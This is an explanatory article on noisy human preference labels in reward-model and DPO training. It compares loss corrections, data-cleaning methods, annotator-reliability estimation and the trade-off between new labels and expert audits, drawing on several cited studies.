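With p at 80% and e at 10%, 74% of labels favour A. To recover p, the team subtracts e from 74% and divides by 1 − 2e, the same correction as for an imperfect expert. This gives 80%. If the team mistakenly uses d (18%) instead of e, it gets 87.5%. For a pair on which 98% of careful people agree, the same mistake gives 110%. No difference in scores can produce a probability above 100%, so training would keep pushing the two scores apart.

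Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the labels. For one label, the ordinary loss L(chosen) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. L(reversed) is what the loss would be if the label pointed the other way. One way to allow for flips is to put the model's probability through the mixture formula above before taking the logarithm. Another is label smoothing, which treats each label as mostly right and slightly wrong:

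$$(1-e)\,L(\text{chosen}) + e\,L(\text{reversed})$$

The third is a corrected loss:

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{chosen}) - e\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2e}$$

If flips are random and e is correct, the corrected loss equals the clean-label loss on average. The L(reversed) terms from right and wrong labels cancel, and the coefficients of L(chosen) add up to (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e.

The annotator who prefers long responses and sometimes misclicks has an error rate of 5% when measured by repeats and 14% when measured by a perfect expert. The table shows how strongly one label from this annotator on the necklace pair pushes up the recorded choice's score relative to the other response's, first when the model already gives that choice a probability of 80%, then when it gives it only 20%.

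| Loss | Push at 80% | Push at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mixture, e = 5% | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Mixture, e = 14% | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Label smoothing, e = 5% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Label smoothing, e = 14% | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Corrected, e = 5% | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Corrected, e = 14% | 0.39 | 0.99 |

The mixture weakens a label most when the model favors the other response. Label smoothing weakens every label, and a label stops pushing once the model gives its preferred response 95% (for a 5% flip rate) or 86% (for 14%). The corrected loss makes every label push harder. Suppose the short response is better, the model gives it 80%, and 14% of labels are random flips. Each correct label then pushes toward the short response with strength 0.39, and each flipped label pushes away with strength 0.99. The average push toward the short response is 0.86 × 0.39 − 0.14 × 0.99, or about 0.20, the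 same as with clean labels. If the team enters 5% instead of 14%, the average push is only 0.10.

The corrected loss makes training less stable because it pushes harder in both directions. It has also done poorly in two comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that skips the reward model. Cao and colleagues tested rDPO, which applies the correction to DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against a reference model's, rDPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 28.1% with one base model and 37.3% with another, compared with 28.5% and 40.8% for plain DPO. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, also found that rDPO scored below plain DPO on all four of their datasets before cleaning. The flip rates may have been wrong for those datasets, or the errors may not have been random.

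### Why one flip rate can't correct a habit

The annotator who prefers long responses has an overall error rate of 14%, because the habit affects a tenth of pairs, and the annotator mislabels 95% of those and 5% of the rest.

Suppose many annotators with this habit label the same pairs, and the team corrects for a flip rate of 14%. On the ordinary pairs, 95% of labels favour the better response, and the correction changes this to (95% − 14%)/72%, or 112.5%. On the affected pairs, the correction changes 5% to −12.5%. Training would push the scores apart without limit on both kinds of pair, and in the wrong direction on the affected ones. Correcting for a flip rate of 5% gives 100% and 0% instead. This removes the slips exactly, but the model still learns to assign a 100% probability to the longer response being better wherever the annotators thought it was.

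Label smoothing would do less damage, but it would make the model less confident about every pair, including those labelled correctly. The affected pairs would need a separate flip rate, and a rate of 95% amounts to reversing their labels. A team that knows which pairs are affected can have them relabelled instead.

### How much random noise can training absorb?

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated human feedback with 13 artificial annotators, each a different combination of language model and prompt. They reversed 25% of the simulated choices at random to imitate people's inconsistency. They fitted reward models to these labels, to human labels and to labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, then trained language models to earn high scores from these reward models.

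With the human labels and the noisy simulated ones, more training at first raised the language model's win rate against a reference model, then lowered it while the reward model's scores kept rising. This pattern, called over-optimisation, did not appear with the single GPT-4 prompt, whose labels were much more consistent. When people judged the results, the model trained on noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, about the same as its 44% before that training. The model trained on the GPT-4 labels won 50%.

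The flips can't explain all of the over-optimisation, because the noisy labels also mixed 13 sets of preferences. Over-optimisation was strongest with both sources of variation, but it seemed to occur with flips alone. Human labels were far less consistent than GPT-4's, yet the model trained on human labels won 55% of comparisons. Inconsistent labels can be more useful than consistent ones if they're closer to what the judges want.

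Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped, but at 30% their models kept only 78.9% to 95.4% of their accuracy. Even these percentages overstate how well the models did, because random guessing is right 50% of the time. If a reward model is right on 70% of pairs with the original labels, random guessing would keep 71% of that accuracy, and a model that keeps 78.9% is right on only 55% of pairs.

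The injected flips also add to any errors the datasets already contained. If 14% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 30% at random brings the total error rate to about 36%. So a measured error rate of 30% in a team's own labels isn't directly comparable to the 30% flip rate in this experiment.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels that compare one response with another on a seven-step scale, from much worse to much better. They replaced some of the labels with random ones and tested the models on two benchmarks of response pairs.

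| Labels replaced at random | Choices reversed (approximate) | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The second column is lower than the first because a random label often falls on the same side as the original or on the tie in the middle. With 25% of labels replaced, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, but RewardBench accuracy fell by nearly four points. Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at this level as matching the baseline. The drop could be chance, since scores differed by about as much between other runs where noise should have mattered little.

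In those other runs, the researchers randomly shifted labels one step up or down, and performance barely changed even when they shifted every label. They call this systematic noise, but the shifts went up and down equally often and never reversed which response was preferred. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model still performs well when labelers have a habit such as choosing the longer response.

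### Why good accuracy can hide the damage

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. With 30% random flips, a 90% preference appears in the labels as 66%. A reward model with enough data will still rank the pair correctly, but the better response's score will lead by about 0.7 points instead of 2.2. Shen and colleagues found that the reward models' probabilities clustered closer to 50% as they added flips.

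Optimisation is a harder test of a reward model than a benchmark because it searches for responses with unusually high scores. Suppose 1% of a language model's responses have a flaw that the reward model mistakes for a strength. A benchmark would contain few such responses, so the reward model's accuracy would hardly drop. But one method that Dubois and colleagues tested generates 1,024 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. At least one of them will almost certainly have the flaw, and it may well get the highest score.

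Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which adding ten percentage points of label noise could cut a trained model's win rate by tens of points. That effect is much larger than the one seen on reward-model benchmarks, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different stages of training.

Patterned errors are likely to do more harm than random flips at the same rate. Random flips favour long responses as often as short ones, so their effects largely cancel as the dataset grows. A habit of favouring long responses pushes the scores in one direction, and the language model can exploit it on every prompt, including the 90% of cases where the habit did not cause a wrong label. Dubois and colleagues found that average response length rose from 278 to 570 characters when the system kept the best of 16 responses. Their human annotators liked longer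 responses, so part of that increase may reflect a real preference, but a mistaken labelling standard that favoured length would have the same effect.

### Dropping, flipping, relabelling and weighting

A team can change the data instead of the loss. Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets. Most of these methods use language models or reward models to flag suspicious pairs. They trained a language model on each cleaned dataset with DPO and had a separate reward model score its responses. The table shows the average scores for one method, which flags a label when most of its six reward models disagree with it.

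| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Five of the flagging methods had both a removing and a flipping version, giving 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removing scored higher than flipping in 16 of them. Removing beat no cleaning in 13 cases, but flipping did so in only three. One exception was Anthropic-HH, where flipping the labels that the whole committee rejected scored 6.84 and removing them scored 6.28. Unanimous rejection is stronger evidence that a label is wrong, so flipping should work better there, but the same rule did badly on PKU-SafeRLHF with either removing or flipping.

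These scores may be too high for datasets that reward models cleaned, because the reward model doing the scoring has similar preferences. For two of the five methods, Yeh and Li also reported the best result from several removal rates, which inflates those methods' scores.

Removing flagged pairs is the best choice when many of them have no good answer. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions and requests for product descriptions without any product data. If every pair had a right answer, removal would never be best, because the team could flip all the flagged labels when most were wrong and leave them alone when most were right. But suppose that of 100 flagged pairs, 30 have the wrong label, 20 have the right one and 50 aren't worth comparing. Flipping all the labels corrects 30, spoils 20 and keeps 50 useless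 pairs in the data. An expert can estimate these three shares by reviewing a sample of the flagged pairs before the team chooses.

A team also can't tell from the overall error rate how many pairs to remove. If 14% of labels are wrong, the 14% that look most suspicious will include many correct ones. When Yeh and Li removed between 10% and 40% of pairs with one reward-based method, the average score on UltraFeedback fell at every removal rate, while the best rate on Anthropic-HH was 30%.

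Relabelling costs more than removal but keeps the pair, which matters most when errors follow a pattern. For example, relabelling the pairs in which a padded response beat a concise one gives the reward model examples that penalise padding, while dropping them does not. Yeh and Li did not test human relabelling. Their closest method reversed labels when GPT-4o scored the rejected response higher, and it lowered the average score on all four datasets. An expert who can look up facts and mark a pair as unusable should do better, but their benchmark doesn't show by how much.

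When independent annotators judge the same pair, the best weight for each vote is the natural logarithm of (1 − e)/e, where e is the annotator's error rate. The weight is 2.9 for an error rate of 5% and 1.8 for 14%. If two annotators with 14% error rates choose one response and a third with 5% chooses the other, the two outweigh the third, and the odds are about two to one that they are right. But if the two both tend to choose by length, the second vote adds almost nothing, and the team should side with the third annotator.

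### Estimating reliability during training

RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, estimates each annotator's error rate while it trains the language model. For each label, it calculates the probability that the label is correct:

$$w = \frac{(1-e)\,p}{(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)}$$

Here p is the current model's probability for the recorded choice. If p is 20%, w is 83% for an annotator with a 5% error rate and 61% for one with a 14% error rate. The method then trains on the label with weight w and on its reverse with weight 1 − w, and sets the annotator's new error rate to one minus the average w. It repeats these steps throughout training. When p falls below the annotator's error rate e, the reverse gets the larger weight, so the method in effect flips the label.

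In one example, the prompt called for a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. Both responses gave the right number, but the one labeled as preferred followed it with a string of unrelated problems and answers, while the rejected one added a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% probability that the label was correct, which seems reasonable.

With DPO, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for one base model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for another. The training datasets didn't identify annotators, so the method treated all the labels as coming from one person. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points. Label smoothing occasionally did better than RE-PO when combined with other training methods.

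The seven-point gain depends on the starting error rate, which was set to 10%. Starting from 1%, 25% or 45% gave win rates of about 31%, only two or three points above plain DPO. A natural use for a repeat check or an audit would be to measure the error rate and start from that, although Cao and colleagues did not try it.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes RGPO, which estimates reliability before training by comparing annotators who judged the same pairs. It first guesses the right answer for each pair, which can be a tie, and calculates how often each annotator gives each answer when a given answer is right. It then uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps. Finally, it drops the pairs whose estimated answer is a tie and gives the rest more weight when reliable annotators agree. With equally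 reliable annotators and the basic weighting formula, a 5-0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3-2 vote gets 0.51.

On MultiPref with DPO, RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 model from 35.6% to 38.3%. Gains with other methods ranged from under a point to about 12 points, and a few scores fell slightly. Much of the benefit may come from dropping contested pairs. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator counted equally. Removing the reliability estimates lowered the win rate to 35.8%, close to plain DPO, while removing the agreement weights lowered it only to 37.5%.

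Neither paper checks its reliability estimates against repeat labels or expert audits. Cao and colleagues took GPT-4o's choices as the truth, added random flips and showed that RE-PO's estimates closely followed the resulting error rates. This shows that RE-PO can measure random flips, which a repeat check can also do. Huang and colleagues rely mainly on benchmark results. They attribute the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref to people who had labelled very few pairs, so a low score would be a poor reason to remove anyone. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify annotators, so they grouped its labels by position in the list, and one position may combine several people.

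Both methods could miss a bias that annotators share. If most annotators prefer long responses, RGPO will treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. RE-PO's model will learn the preference from their labels, then rate those labels as likely to be correct. Either method would give a low reliability score to an annotator who dislikes padding. MultiPref includes both regular annotators and domain experts, so researchers could at least check whether the experts get higher scores.

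### Another 1,000 labels or 1,000 checks?

If errors are random flips, 1,000 labels on close pairs with error rate e carry about as much information as 1,000 × (1 − 2e)² clean labels. That is 810 clean labels at a 5% error rate and 518 at 14%.

Suppose the annotators with the 14% error rate make their errors at random, and an expert who is never wrong checks 1,000 of their existing labels and corrects the wrong ones. Those labels go from being worth 518 clean labels to being worth 1,000, a gain of 482. Buying 1,000 new labels from the same annotators would add the equivalent of 518 clean labels. At equal prices, correcting old labels is better only if the error rate is above about 15%. If an expert label costs five times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold rises to about 30%. Wrong labels destroy more information on clearer pairs, so both thresholds are lower there, at about 7% and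 20% on pairs where 90% of careful people agree.

By this calculation, correcting labels one at a time is rarely the best use of an expert's time. Checks are far more useful when they change how the team treats thousands of other labels. For example, if an audit reveals that labellers misread a guideline, the team can relabel every affected pair, whereas collecting another 1,000 labels under the old guideline would only repeat the mistake.

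Most of the benefit of an audit comes from the first few hundred checks. With an error rate of 14% and a perfect expert, auditing 200 pairs gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and auditing 1,000 gives about 2. If the first 200 show few errors and no pattern, the money for the other 800 is probably better spent on new labels.

The value of new labels depends on how many the team already has. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling a summarisation dataset raised reward-model accuracy by 1.1 points. In their own experiments, each doubling raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 points for the dataset that benefited most. At these rates, adding 1,000 labels to 2,000 would raise accuracy by roughly 0.6 to 2.7 points, but adding them to 50,000 would raise it by about 0.1 points at most. More data didn't always help on RewardBench, where the type of data often mattered more than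 the amount. A large project should therefore collect its next 1,000 labels on prompts that its dataset covers badly.

These calculations need a direct test. The experiments above used models of at most about eight billion parameters, and their injected errors were random. A better experiment would check a group of annotators with both repeats and audits, then spend equal amounts on new labels, on expert corrections, and on revised guidelines with targeted relabelling. It would train a model on each resulting dataset and have experts judge the responses blind at several stages of optimisation. Repeating the experiment with randomly flipped labels, and then with a habit of favouring longer responses at the same error rate, would show how much more harm the habit does.
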